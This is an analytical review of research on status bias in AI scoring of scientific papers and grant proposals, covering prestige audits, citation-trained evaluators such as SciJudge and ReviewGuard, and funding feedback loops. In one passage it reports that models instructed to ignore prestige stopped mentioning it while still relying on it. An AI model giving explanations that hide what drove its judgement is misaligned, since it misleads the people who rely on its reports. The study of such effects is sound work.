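A well-known author's name can affect an AI's score much more than a university's name. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) asked four models whether a leading journal should publish each of 330 economics papers, on a scale from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is). They showed the models each paper once with no author, once under each of 20 names (ten leading economists and ten random names) and once with each of six universities.

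GPT-4o mini rated papers 0.39 points higher with the name of a leading male economist than with no name. This difference is about two-thirds of the standard deviation of its scores across papers, and larger than the gap between its scores for papers from journals ranked 1 to 25 and those from journals ranked 51 to 75. Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 also favoured leading economists, but Claude 3.5 Haiku did not. All three models that favoured them raised scores more for the men than for the women. Random names made no significant difference.

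All four models gave higher scores to papers with an MIT or Harvard affiliation. Gemma also gave lower scores to papers from universities in Singapore, Thailand and South Africa than to papers with no affiliation.

The random names had no academic careers attached, so the experiment can't separate the bonus for being a prominent economist from the bonus for being an economist at all. An earlier version of the study also included lesser-known economists, and the models rated the prominent ones significantly higher.

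A model can recognise a famous name only if the name was in its training data, whereas a CV gives it new information. Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, tested the effects of famous names and CVs separately with four models. They had a language model write an impressive CV and an unimpressive one for the first author of each of 500 abstracts. For another 1,000 abstracts, they replaced the first author with a well-known researcher in the same field.

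Unimpressive CVs lowered the scores more consistently than impressive CVs or famous names raised them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, showed no significant response to impressive CVs but one of the strongest responses to unimpressive ones. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, was the least affected overall. Sajeva and Merialdo suggest that larger models may be more vulnerable because they retain more information about authors and institutions. This is plausible for famous names, but it explains less about invented CVs, which give every model information about the author directly.

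Unimpressive CVs may have had a stronger effect partly because scores were capped at 5. Many abstracts already had full marks, so an impressive CV couldn't raise them. Sajeva and Merialdo dealt with this by looking for increases among the lowest-scoring tenth of abstracts and decreases among the highest-scoring tenth. But extreme scores tend to move back towards the average when anything in the prompt changes, which would look like a bonus at the bottom and a penalty at the top. Adding a neutral CV would have shown how much of the change was unrelated to status.

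### Audits that found little or no bias

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) found no effect of affiliation in two open models that scored 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026.

| Affiliation | Qwen2.5-VL 72B, average out of 10 | Pixtral Large, average out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Prestigious university | 7.44 | 7.13 |
| Invented university with a modest name | 7.38 | 7.08 |
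| No author | 7.43 | 7.11 |

But these models barely distinguished good papers from bad ones. Human reviewers gave an average of 3.4 to papers that the conference clearly rejected and 6.8 to those it clearly accepted, while Pixtral's averages for all groups of papers were within about 0.2 points of one another. Its 0.05-point difference between prestigious and obscure universities may be due to chance, but it is about a quarter of that range. The models also found only 12 percent of the errors that Alharbi had inserted into some of the papers when given an ordinary prompt.

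Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research*, also found no affiliation bias. They asked five open models to guess which quarter of a journal ranking each of 200 papers came from. Affiliation had a negligible association with the models' answers (Cramér's V of about 0.10 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1). But the models chose the right quarter only 25 to 35 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The contrast in prestige was also weak, because the high-status affiliation was the NIH and the low-status one was the Walter Reed Army Institute, which is fairly well known in medicine.

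A scorer that gives nearly every paper the same mark can't favour famous authors much, but it is of little use to a funder. The economics study found a more encouraging pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose scores followed journal rank. Famous names did not significantly raise its scores, although MIT and Harvard affiliations did. So a model can tell papers apart to some extent without responding to every kind of status signal.

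### Are models less biased than people?

None of these audits gave people and models the same papers under the same names, which would be the best comparison. Shen and colleagues cite an early test by von Wedel and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 reviewed 30 abstracts under different affiliations. Acceptance rates differed by 1.7 percentage points between higher- and lower-ranked affiliations, compared with 12.5 points in earlier research on human reviewers. The two figures come from different submissions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

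The effects can also be compared roughly using odds. In the audit by Howell and colleagues, moving from a less prestigious university to an elite one multiplied the odds of escaping rejection by about 1.08. With human reviewers, a top-50 university multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by 1.58 in the experiment by Tomkins and colleagues, and the laureate's name multiplied the odds of escaping rejection by about 3.2 in Huber's.

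These numbers probably overstate the gap. The papers in Howell's audit had already appeared in a leading journal, so few were close to rejection, and the effect could be larger for weaker papers. The estimate from Tomkins and colleagues may also be too high. When Nielsen and colleagues changed only the university on an abstract, human ratings barely changed. GPT-4o mini therefore looks less sensitive to universities than people were in some studies, but this is not enough to conclude that models in general are fairer.

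### Newer models and grant proposals

Most of the models in these audits were old by late 2026, as the release dates show.

| Audit | Models and release dates | What they scored |
|---|---|---|
| Howell and colleagues | GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 10 journal papers |
| Macharla Vasu and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B (July 2024); Mistral Small (September 2024); Ministral 8B (October 2024); two DeepSeek-R1 distilled models (January 2025); Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite (February 2025); QwQ 32B (March 2025) | 252 conference papers |
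| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | GPT-4o mini (July 2024); Claude 3.5 Haiku (November 2024); Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024); Gemma 3 27B (March 2025) | 330 journal papers |
| Sajeva and Merialdo | Mixtral 8x7B (December 2023); Llama 3 8B and 70B (April 2024); Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1,500 abstracts |
| Alharbi | Pixtral Large (November 2024); Qwen2.5-VL 72B (January 2025) | 165 conference papers |
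| Shen and colleagues | Mistral 7B (September 2023); Gemma 2 9B (June 2024); Qwen 2.5 7B (September 2024); Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024); DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen 14B (January 2025) | 200 journal papers |
| Popov | GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon (all current in October 2026) | 4 human-written and 90 AI-written texts |

Popov shows that names can still affect the scores recent models give. The average difference between "Sergey" and "Chen" was about 0.05 points or less. But changing the label in the file name could move Claude Sonnet 5.5's average score for a single document by as much as 0.85 points. Most of Sonnet's response to labels varied from one document to another, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon were more consistent. None of the labels indicated prestige, and the models judged only the quality of the writing, so the study doesn't show whether a famous scientist's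 name would raise the scores they give research.

More direct evidence on prestige comes from a related task, recommending papers to read. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) found that eight models changed 39.2 percent of their recommendations when only information about authority changed, generally in favour of the more prestigious option. The frontier commercial models were also affected, but less than the small open ones. They ran without extended reasoning and received only titles and abstracts, so authority might have less effect on a scorer that processes whole papers.

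Where a paper was published affected these recommendations more than the author's university did. This could matter for funding because applicants usually list the journals they have published in.

None of these audits used grant proposals, so their results may not apply to funding decisions. A proposal has no findings to judge, so a scorer might rely more on the applicant's reputation, as human readers seem to do when quality is hard to assess. The audits also used general language models, and an evaluator trained on citations could behave differently.

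### Is hiding the names enough?

Both Howell and colleagues and Pataranutaporn and colleagues recommend removing names and affiliations before scoring. This should be easier with a model than with a person, because a person can search for the title online, while a model without web access receives only the text its operator provides.

But the model may already have information about the authors from its training. When Howell and colleagues removed the authors' names from their ten papers, GPT-4o mini could still correctly identify who wrote six of them. It had no internet access, and the papers had come out too recently to be in its training data, but Howell and colleagues explain that the titles and authors' names had appeared there, particularly for papers that had already attracted media attention. They altered the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify the authors.

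This result also makes the other audits harder to interpret, because several used recent papers to stop models from recognising them. Economics papers often circulate for years as working papers before a journal publishes them, so a model may recognise even a newly published one. If it links the paper to its real author, a false name may have less effect than it would on an unfamiliar paper.

Changing the title may not be enough if a model can infer the author from the topic. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) found that models could narrow the likely authors down to a small group, more efficiently than people could. They used only the titles and abstracts of papers published after the models' training.

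A confidential grant proposal is less likely than a published paper to be in a model's training data. But applicants often propose to continue their published work and describe it in similar words, so a model that can't recognise the proposal might still connect it with their earlier papers.

Other clues are harder to remove without losing useful information:

- **References** often include many of the applicant's own papers. Alharbi removed reference lists from blinded manuscripts for this reason, but reviewers of a proposal may need them to check whether the idea is new.
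- **Equipment** can identify a laboratory or show that it is rich, but it also helps to show whether the project is feasible.
- **Writing style** may suggest an author's identity or first language. Rewriting every proposal in a standard style would hide some of this, but could also change its meaning.
- **The topic** has to stay, even if only a few well-known groups work on it.

None of these audits changed such clues one at a time, so it is unclear how much they affect scores once names are removed. A fair test would change the clue while leaving the science unchanged, for example by replacing a laboratory's own microscope with guaranteed access to an identical shared one. Checking whether anonymous papers from famous laboratories score higher wouldn't be enough, because those papers may be better. Even if a model can identify an author, it may not use that information when scoring. Researchers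 could test this by comparing a paper's scores before and after small changes that make its author unrecognisable.

If a funder hides names, it should hide them for everyone. In Howell's audit, papers with no named author were rejected more often than papers from less prestigious universities. Popov also found that a person's name in the file name tended to raise the score compared with no label. Applicants who left identifying details in their proposals might therefore gain an advantage over those who followed the rules. But the evidence is mixed, since random names made no significant difference in the economics study.

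Telling a model to ignore prestige looks less reliable. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* reports that mild instructions to do so backfired in frontier models from more than one company. Instructions also reduced how often models mentioned authority faster than they reduced its effect on recommendations. A model might therefore stop mentioning a famous university in its explanation while still basing its choice partly on it.

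A funder also has to decide whether to hide the applicant's record, which may help show whether they can carry out the project. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that a long publication list affected ratings more than the university did. If the funder removed the name and university but kept the publication list, the stronger status signal would remain.

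## What does a model learn when it is trained on citation counts?

A citation-trained evaluator learns to predict which papers other scientists will cite. The best ones do this well without the authors' names, and one recent system appears to identify some papers that reviewers rejected but scientists later cited heavily. It is less clear whether such models weaken the Matthew effect, because status already raises the citation counts they learn from, and a test that measures success by citations also rewards a model for predicting that increase.

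### From author records to text

Weis and Jacobson (2021), in *Learning on knowledge graph dynamics provides an early warning of impactful research*, described DELPHI, an early system of this kind that flags biotechnology papers likely to become important. Its inputs explicitly included measures of each paper's place in the network of scientific literature and of its authors' records. Weis and Jacobson proposed using it to help choose what to fund.

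DELPHI was trained to predict which papers would be in the top 5 percent by "time-rescaled node centrality", which measures how well connected a paper becomes in the network, allowing for its age. These papers held over 35 percent of all impact by that measure. Weis and Jacobson criticised citation-based metrics as imperfect and easily manipulated, but their own target has many of the same faults, because a paper becomes central mainly by being cited.

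When its developers tested DELPHI on past research, it identified every pioneering paper on an experts' list of key biotechnologies, sometimes within a year of publication, according to MIT News' *Using machine learning to predict high-impact research*. That is a good sign, but a list of known successes can't show how often the system flags papers that turn out to have little impact.

Jacobson hoped the approach would be more inclusive, and Weis said it was already finding "hidden gems", according to MIT Media Lab's *Using machine learning to predict high-impact research*. It might well find some, but if well-known authors get extra citations because they are well known, a model that receives their records can learn this pattern and score their papers higher.

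Later systems mostly use the paper's text. For *ForeCite* (2025), Hull and Bihlo added a final layer to pretrained language models to predict a paper's average citations per month. They trained and tested the models on biomedical papers from 2000 to 2024. The largest model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.826 with the actual citation rates.

This is impressive, but some of the result probably comes from distinguishing heavily cited fields from lightly cited ones, because Hull and Bihlo did not normalise citations by field. The model may also have learned about some of the older papers during pretraining. A separate test avoided this problem by training a small model released in 2022 on papers from before 2023 and evaluating it on later ones. Its correlation was 0.71 for the first month of new papers, but only 0.51 over the whole period up to spring 2025. Topics change, and newer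 papers have had less time to collect citations, which makes their citation rates noisier.

ForeCite doesn't exclude status completely either, because the input kept some details such as the journal's name. Hull and Bihlo measured which words most affected the predictions and found that the models consistently used authors' names only for the most prominent authors. Most of the weight was on titles and abstracts, though removing either one barely reduced accuracy.

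### What a prediction leaves out

To see how training on citations could reduce the Matthew effect, we can split a paper's citation count $c$ into the parts described earlier: the quality of the work $q$, the popularity of the topic $t$, the status of the authors $a$ and luck $e$. Real citations don't add up this neatly, but as a simplification,

$$c = q + t + a + e.$$

The best prediction a model can make from an input $x$, such as an abstract, is then

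$$E[c \mid x] = E[q \mid x] + E[t \mid x] + E[a \mid x].$$

The model's prediction leaves out luck, because nothing in the abstract shows who will happen to notice the paper first. A good prediction may therefore be a fairer measure of a paper than its actual citation count. In the music experiment by Salganik and colleagues, a middling song could become a hit in one world and fail in another. A model trained on all eight worlds could only have given such songs middling scores.

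The status bonus also shrinks, but only to the extent that the input hides the authors' status. DELPHI's input included their records, so it could learn most of the bonus. A model that receives only an abstract has to infer status from indirect clues, though Gloire and Mitra's results suggest that these clues can be informative. Accuracy measures only how well the model predicts the total, not how much of the prediction comes from each part.

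### SciJudge

The most thorough attempt to train a model on citations is SciJudge. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) present it in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* as evidence that AI can learn to judge which research is worth doing. They started with 2.1 million papers from the preprint server arXiv, published by the end of 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, which removes much of the advantage of working in a busy field. They kept a pair only if one paper had at least eight more citations than the other and the gap was at least 30 percent of the higher count. This left 720,341 pairs, about 83 percent of them in physics.

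For each pair, the model receives the two titles, abstracts and publication dates, but no names or institutions. It writes some reasoning and then answers A or B. Reinforcement learning trains the model by making it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The reward is 1 if the model picks the more cited paper and 0 if it doesn't.

The model makes eight attempts at each pair, and the training compares each attempt with the others:

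$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{average reward}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}}.$$

If six of the eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 0.6 and each wrong one about −1.7, so training strengthens the reasoning that led to right answers and more sharply weakens the reasoning that led to wrong ones. If all eight attempts are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison. Because the reward depends only on the final letter, an explanation based on scientific value is weak evidence that scientific value determined the answer.

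Tong and colleagues trained eight open models this way. The table shows the results for the best one, which is based on Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. The researchers asked about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25 percent.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| More cited paper, same fields and years as in training | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
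| More cited paper, published in 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| More cited paper, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Paper with more online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Paper with higher review scores at ICLR | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |

The result for 2025 papers matters because the model could not have learned their citation counts in training. Some of these papers came out before the base model, but accuracy was still 81.4 percent on those from September to December 2025, after its release. The skill also partly carries over between fields. When Tong and colleagues trained a version only on computer science, its accuracy in physics rose from 64.4 to 70.9 percent, so it must have learned something more general than a list of fashionable topics in computer science.

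But these are fairly easy comparisons. In the main test, the more cited paper had at least twice as many citations as the other, and at least 32 more. Funders have the most trouble choosing between proposals of similar merit near the funding line, and no test of this kind shows how well the model would do that.

The pairs from ICLR, the machine learning conference, were even further apart. Tong and colleagues dropped papers on which the reviewers disagreed or lacked confidence, then took papers only from the top and bottom tenths by review score. The typical gap was 6.1 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Telling an outstanding submission from a very poor one is useful for triage, but it is much easier than ranking the good ones.

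Even so, the ICLR result is the best evidence that SciJudge learned more than popularity. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of only 0.148 between review scores and citation rates among 4,920 accepted ICLR papers. If both followed a bell curve with that correlation, a perfect predictor of citations would pick the higher-rated paper in only about 65 percent of pairs with one paper from the top tenth of review scores and one from the bottom tenth. The correlation across all submissions is probably higher, because accepted papers have a narrower range of scores. But SciJudge's 88.5 percent still suggests that it recognises qualities that reviewers value and citations only partly reflect.

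The model had most of that ability before the citation training, when its accuracy was already 76.8 percent. A shared response to famous names is unlikely to explain its agreement with ICLR's reviewers, because ICLR has hidden authors' names from them since 2018. But the same training also made the model better at predicting attention on social media and in the news, which Tong and colleagues acknowledge is not a measure of scientific quality.

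One of their examples shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. The model correctly predicted that a paper on a new training algorithm would get more citations than one on generating training data. Its stated reason was that algorithms stay useful for longer. That may be true, but the algorithm paper also came from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, whose work many researchers follow closely, and its topic was fashionable. Any of these could explain the citations, and the model gets the same reward whichever it relied on.

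### Two papers by the same author

Tong and colleagues tried to rule out the effect of status by testing SciJudge on 541 pairs of computer science papers. Both papers in a pair were by the same professor, from the same three months and in the same narrow subject area. One had at least twice as many citations as the other, and at least 12 more. If SciJudge worked only by guessing which author was more famous, training should not have helped on these pairs.

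Training improved the accuracy of both Qwen3 models by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points across this test and another with 245 pairs of papers on closely similar topics. The larger model gained about as much on ordinary computer science pairs (10.1 points). The smaller model gained much more on ordinary pairs (20.6 points), which might mean that part of its usual skill comes from differences between authors. But the same-author pairs could also have smaller citation gaps, which would make them harder.

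The test has two weaknesses. First, papers that share a professor can have different co-authors, one of whom may be famous. Second, Tong and colleagues removed papers that overlapped with their main test, but they don't report removing papers that the model had trained on. The same-author papers date from 2015 to 2024, the same period as much of the training data, so the model may have memorized some of the answers.

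If we accept the result, SciJudge learned something about papers, in addition to anything it may have learned about authors. This counts against the simplest worry about citation training. But the result doesn't show that author status has no effect on the model's scores when it compares papers by different authors, because status cancels out when both papers have the same author.

Suppose a model adds two points to any paper that looks like the work of a famous laboratory. If two papers from that laboratory deserve 7 and 5, the model gives them 9 and 7, so the bonus doesn't change their order. But the paper that deserves 5 now scores higher than a paper from an unknown laboratory that deserves 6. This model and an unbiased one would still get the same result on the same-author test.

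An ordinary citation test could favour the biased model. If other scientists also give the famous laboratory two extra points' worth of citations, its weaker paper will be cited more, and the biased model's answer will count as correct. Training also encourages this bias, because the model gets more reward if it uses clues to the authors' status. Matching papers by field and date doesn't prevent this, because famous and unknown laboratories work in the same fields at the same time.

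A prestige audit might also miss the problem, because SciJudge doesn't receive names. To detect it, researchers would need pairs of papers whose authors differ in standing and a measure of quality that doesn't depend on citations. Tong and colleagues say that their controls cannot remove every bias in citation data.

### ReviewGuard and the rejected papers

A funder might still want a citation-trained evaluator if it finds good work that reviewers miss. Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) claim in *ReviewGuard* that their system, which rates machine learning papers from 1 to 10, does this. They first trained a small open model, Qwen2-7B, to write reviews like a human reviewer's. They then used reinforcement learning to move its ratings towards the papers' later citation counts.

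For a paper with $c$ citations, the ideal rating is $\hat{c} = \min(10, c/5)$, so any paper with 50 or more citations should get a 10. If the model gives a rating of $r$, the reward is

$$R = 10 - 1.8\,|r - \hat{c}| + 4 \cdot \mathbb{1}[c > 150 \text{ and } r \ge 7],$$

where the last term adds 4 points when the model gives at least a 7 to a paper with more than 150 citations. Take a paper with 200 citations, for which the ideal rating is 10. A rating of 8 earns $10 - 3.6 + 4 = 10.4$, while a rating of 5 earns only $10 - 9 = 1$.

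Rasool and colleagues tested ReviewGuard on 2,365 papers that conferences had rejected and other venues later published. They report that 10.2 percent of the papers that went on to have high impact received a rating of at least 7 from ReviewGuard, while only 1.8 percent had received such a rating from human reviewers.

This comparison is unfair to the reviewers. Every paper in the test had been rejected, usually after poor ratings, so hardly any could have had a 7 from the original reviewers. A second group of reviewers, no better than the first, would also have given more of these papers a 7, because reviewers disagree so much. A fair test would compare ReviewGuard with new reviewers.

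ReviewGuard also tended to give higher ratings than the reviewers did. Its ratings averaged 6.08 for the 1,000 most cited of these papers, compared with the reviewers' 5.11, and were higher on average even for the least cited hundred. A scorer that tends to rate papers higher will flag more papers of every kind. An editor or funder needs to know how many of the flagged papers turn out to be worth the extra attention, but Rasool and colleagues don't report how many low-impact papers also got a 7.

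The definition of high impact is also unclear. Rasool and colleagues describe these papers as the top 12 percent of the rejected papers by citations, with at least 120 citations each. Twelve percent of 2,365 is about 284 papers, but their figures for the most cited papers, in groups of 100, show that the 12 percent and the 120 citations can't both be right.

| Rank by citations | Average citations | Average reviewer rating | Average ReviewGuard rating |
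|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 214.0 | 5.32 | 6.48 |
| 101–200 | 46.7 | 5.14 | 6.35 |
| 201–300 | 27.5 | 5.10 | 6.39 |
| 901–1,000 | 5.8 | 5.06 | 5.37 |

If 284 papers had at least 120 citations, the second group could not average 47. An appendix gives another definition, the top quarter of papers. The examples don't settle the matter, because only three of the ten papers Rasool and colleagues list as rescued were rated 7 or higher.

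Other figures are also hard to reconcile. The reviewers' average ratings hardly change from the most cited group to the least cited, yet Rasool and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.492 between those ratings and citations. They report correlations for ReviewGuard of 0.776 on the 1,000 most cited rejected papers, 0.612 on all 2,365, and 0.427 on the 1,000 most cited accepted papers. But when they compare ReviewGuard with other models, apparently on those same accepted papers, they give its correlation as 0.776. DeepSeek-R1, a general model with no special training on citations, reached 0.748 in that comparison. If 0.427 is the right figure for ReviewGuard, the general model did much better.

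ReviewGuard's ratings seem to follow citations better than the reviewers' did, since they fall from 6.48 in the most cited group to 5.37 in the least cited. But part of this could come from recognising fashionable topics. The reward does not adjust for field, as Rasool and colleagues acknowledge, so a solid paper with ten citations in a small area has an ideal rating of 2. All ten of the rescued examples are about large language models or related systems that also process images, which were among the busiest topics in the field.

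Hindsight may also have helped. One of the examples is MMBench, a benchmark for models that process images and text. ICLR rejected it in 2024, and it later had 1,618 citations. The base model, Qwen2, also came out in 2024, after MMBench had been circulating as a preprint for about a year. Qwen2's pretraining data could have included other papers that used MMBench, so it may have learned that MMBench was important before ReviewGuard's developers started working with the model.

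### Good work that nobody cited

Even a perfect version of ReviewGuard could not be shown to find good work that the whole community ignored, because such work counts as bad in both training and testing. It could still usefully correct reviewers who undervalued work that other scientists later used.

Suppose a sound and original paper by an unknown author gets five citations, so its ideal rating is 1. If the model rates it 8, the reward formula gives −2.6, which the developers raise to the minimum reward of 1. If the model rates it 1, the reward is 10. A worthless paper with five citations produces the same rewards, so they don't train the model to tell the two papers apart.

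Mendel's work is one of the examples that troubled Merton. A model trained on how scientists received it in his lifetime would have been rewarded for giving it a low score. Hull and Bihlo make the same point about Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computability, which they say went almost uncited for decades. They conclude that citation prediction should support human judgement without replacing it.

Counting citations over only a short period makes this worse. Tong and colleagues counted citations to the 2025 papers in July 2026, when the papers were at most 18 months old. Rasool and colleagues say they used the first two years after publication. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found that highly novel papers often take longer than that to be recognised. A model that learns from early citations will therefore tend to undervalue them. Waiting fifteen years would help, but the model would then learn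 only from papers at least fifteen years old.

There is still a reasonable case for learning from citations instead of reviews. A few reviewers decide whether to accept a paper, while its citations come from many scientists, including some in other fields. If those scientists favour famous authors less than reviewers do, a model trained on citations should pick up less of that bias. They may, since an HHMI appointment had a modest effect on citations, while a laureate's name had a very large effect on Huber's reviewers. But the gap in fame was far larger in Huber's experiment, and nobody has compared the two biases for the same authors.

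### Do citations and experts agree?

The lack of a separate measure of quality would matter less if expert judgments and citation counts generally favoured the same papers. In *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two using H1 Connect, a service on which biomedical researchers recommend papers they think important. The models they tested received only titles and abstracts, and those given special training were trained on the experts' choices, not on citations.

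In the easier task, a model had to distinguish papers that at least three experts had recommended from papers in the same journal issues that no expert had recommended. The best model, a version of GPT-4o mini trained on the experts' choices, was right 84 percent of the time. Its choices also correlated with field-normalised citations (0.58), although it had not been trained on them. In SciJudge's ICLR result, the transfer was in the opposite direction, from citations to expert opinion. Together, the two results suggest that expert opinion and citations have something in common that a model can learn from an abstract.

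That common element may include more than quality. A paper may have no recommendations because no expert on the service happened to read it, and Merton argued that scientists choose what to read partly by the author's name. Fame could therefore raise both recommendations and citations.

Agreement was much weaker for finer judgements. In a second task, each paper had been recommended by one expert, who had rated it good, very good or exceptional. The best model matched the expert's rating only 46 percent of the time, compared with about 33 percent for guessing. A three-way ranking by citations matched the experts' ratings for only about 40 percent of papers. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5's ratings followed citations more closely than the experts' ratings did. So a scorer that gets better at predicting citations does not necessarily get closer to what experts think, at least among papers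 that are already good.

Hoepner and colleagues found a similarly weak correlation between review scores and citation rates in computer science, 0.193 across about 15,000 accepted papers from several venues. At NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, it was about 0.1 or less. A funder therefore can't treat one measure as a substitute for the other. The low correlation doesn't show that citations are the worse measure, because expert reviewers make large errors too.

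In October 2026, Gao, Li and colleagues published *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, which tested ten recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 300 papers from six disciplines. Its "gold standard" is an index that they calculated from publication data, with no expert ratings. Citations make up 29.5 percent of the index and the standing of the journal 15.3 percent. The number of authors and countries on the paper makes up 10.1 percent, more than the 8.9 percent for breaking with earlier research. Gao and colleagues chose the weights by testing how well each part predicted citations and journal standing for 998 papers in quantum physics, then applied them to every discipline, including medicine and finance.

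A high score on this benchmark therefore shows that a model can estimate a paper's conventional markers of success. As expected, most of the models did better when they could look up data such as citation counts and journal names, since the benchmark's scores are partly based on these. The models' scores had almost no correlation with the benchmark's on the three parts of the index meant to capture novelty and disruption. Either the models or the formulas could be at fault, since novelty is hard to measure from references and keywords. Gao and colleagues plan to add expert ratings, which could help to identify the cause.

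### From papers to proposals

All of these tests used finished papers, whose abstracts usually report results. A striking result attracts citations, but a proposal can offer only an idea and a plan.

Hoepner and colleagues measured how much a model's citation predictions depend on seeing a paper's results, using papers in computational linguistics. A simple model picked the more cited of two papers 66.5 percent of the time from the title and abstract, and 61.5 percent of the time from the research hypothesis alone. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so the model lost about 30 percent of its advantage over guessing when it didn't see the results. A larger model such as SciJudge might lose less, but nobody has tested it this way.

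Tong and colleagues trained a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose research ideas that SciJudge would rate highly. Three other language models then predicted which ideas would get more citations, and Scientific Thinker's ideas beat those of the same model without this training in 81.5 percent of comparisons. Nobody carried out any of the research, so the result shows only that the models' predictions of what scientists would cite largely agree.

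## What happens when AI scores steer funding and become training data?

If a funder uses an AI evaluator trained on citations, its scores help decide who gets money. The funded research produces papers, and other scientists cite some of them. Developers can then use those citations to train the next version of the evaluator. If the evaluator slightly overrates well-known groups, they could therefore get more money and, a few years later, more citations, which would look like evidence that they deserved the money.

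No study has yet followed this whole loop in real funding. Funders have used AI scorers in only a few rounds, and papers from those rounds have had little time to be cited. The evidence consists of theory, simulations, and studies of single steps in the loop.

### Predictions that change the outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Its example is a bank that expects a customer to default on a loan and therefore charges a high interest rate. The higher payments make default more likely, which makes the bank's forecast look better than it was. In research, a low score could leave a group without the staff and equipment it needed to produce well-cited work.

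Machine learning normally assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the data depend on the model. If $\theta$ stands for the model's settings, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the data that appear once people act on its predictions. Developers who notice that the data have changed usually retrain the model, which means choosing the settings with the smallest average error on the latest data:

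$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z;\theta),$$

where $\ell$ is the error on a single case $Z$. If retraining gives the same settings again, the model is "performatively stable". Its predictions then fit the world that it helped to create.

One of their toy examples, a biased coin, is easy to apply to funding. Suppose that before anyone uses a scorer, 60 percent of papers from well-known groups and 40 percent of papers from unknown groups become highly cited. The first model learns these rates, and the funder moves money towards the well-known groups. For every point the model's prediction is above or below 50 percent, the money moves the true rate 0.3 points above or below its original value, so the rates become 63 and 37 percent. A model retrained on the new data predicts 63 and 37, so the funder moves a little more money and the rates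 become 63.9 and 36.1. With further retraining, they settle at about 64.3 and 35.7.

The gap has grown from 20 points to almost 29, but the final model's predictions are exactly right, so a funder that checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong.

Perdomo and colleagues also work out which model would have the smallest error after people act on its predictions. In this example, it would predict 75 and 25 percent, and the true rates would be 67.5 and 32.5. This model exaggerates the gap, but its average squared error is smaller than the stable model's because lopsided outcomes are easier to predict than outcomes near 50 percent. Choosing the model with the smallest error would therefore leave the unknown groups worse off than choosing the stable one.

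Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a stable model when the error measure is well behaved and the data respond only weakly to changes in the model. If the response is too strong, successive models can swing back and forth indefinitely. Stability doesn't guarantee low error either, since *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which methods that look for a stable model end up with the one with the largest error.

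### Learning only from the winners

By choosing which projects to fund, a funder also chooses which results it will see. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in software that sends police to neighbourhoods with many recorded crimes. Officers record crimes where they go, and the software uses those records to help decide where to send them next.

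They modelled the process with an urn, much as Price did for citations. In a version for research, a funder supports one of two groups in each round, choosing at random in proportion to their past successes. If the funded group succeeds, the funder adds that success to the group's record, while the other group has no chance to add to its own in that round.

Suppose the groups are equally good and each starts with one success. The first group's share of the money will eventually settle, and it is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. If each group starts with ten successes, the share will usually settle between about 29 and 71 percent. Early luck therefore matters most for groups with short records. Collecting more data doesn't correct the split, because the funder collects it in proportion to its own earlier choices.

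When one group is slightly better, the result is more extreme. Ensign and colleagues show that if one neighbourhood has a crime rate of 10 percent and the other 11 percent, the software will eventually send all the police to the second. They also ran the model with estimates of drug crime in two Oakland districts. The true rates justified a split of about 57 to 43, but the model converged on sending all the police to the district with more crime.

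Crimes that residents report themselves don't depend on where the police go. Including them made the error smaller but didn't remove it. For a funder, the closest equivalent is work that a group produces with somebody else's money.

The runaway effect comes from counting totals. A group that gets 90 percent of the money and produces 90 percent of the successes may be no better than its rival. To correct this, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding each record from a place with a probability equal to that place's share of police visits, so that frequent visits no longer inflate its total. An evaluator such as SciJudge is less exposed to this problem because it compares individual papers, so a group gains nothing directly from having produced more of them. A scorer that considers an applicant's total citations or past grants is much more exposed.

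The correction needs at least some results from both groups. A funder that sees results only from the projects it funds tends to correct estimates that are too high, but its low estimates can last. Suppose it funds any kind of project that it expects to succeed at least 20 percent of the time. It thinks one kind succeeds 30 percent of the time, when the true figure is 10, and another succeeds 10 percent of the time, when the true figure is 30. It funds the first kind, sees fewer projects succeed than it expected and lowers its estimate. It never funds the second kind, so it never learns that its estimate was too low.

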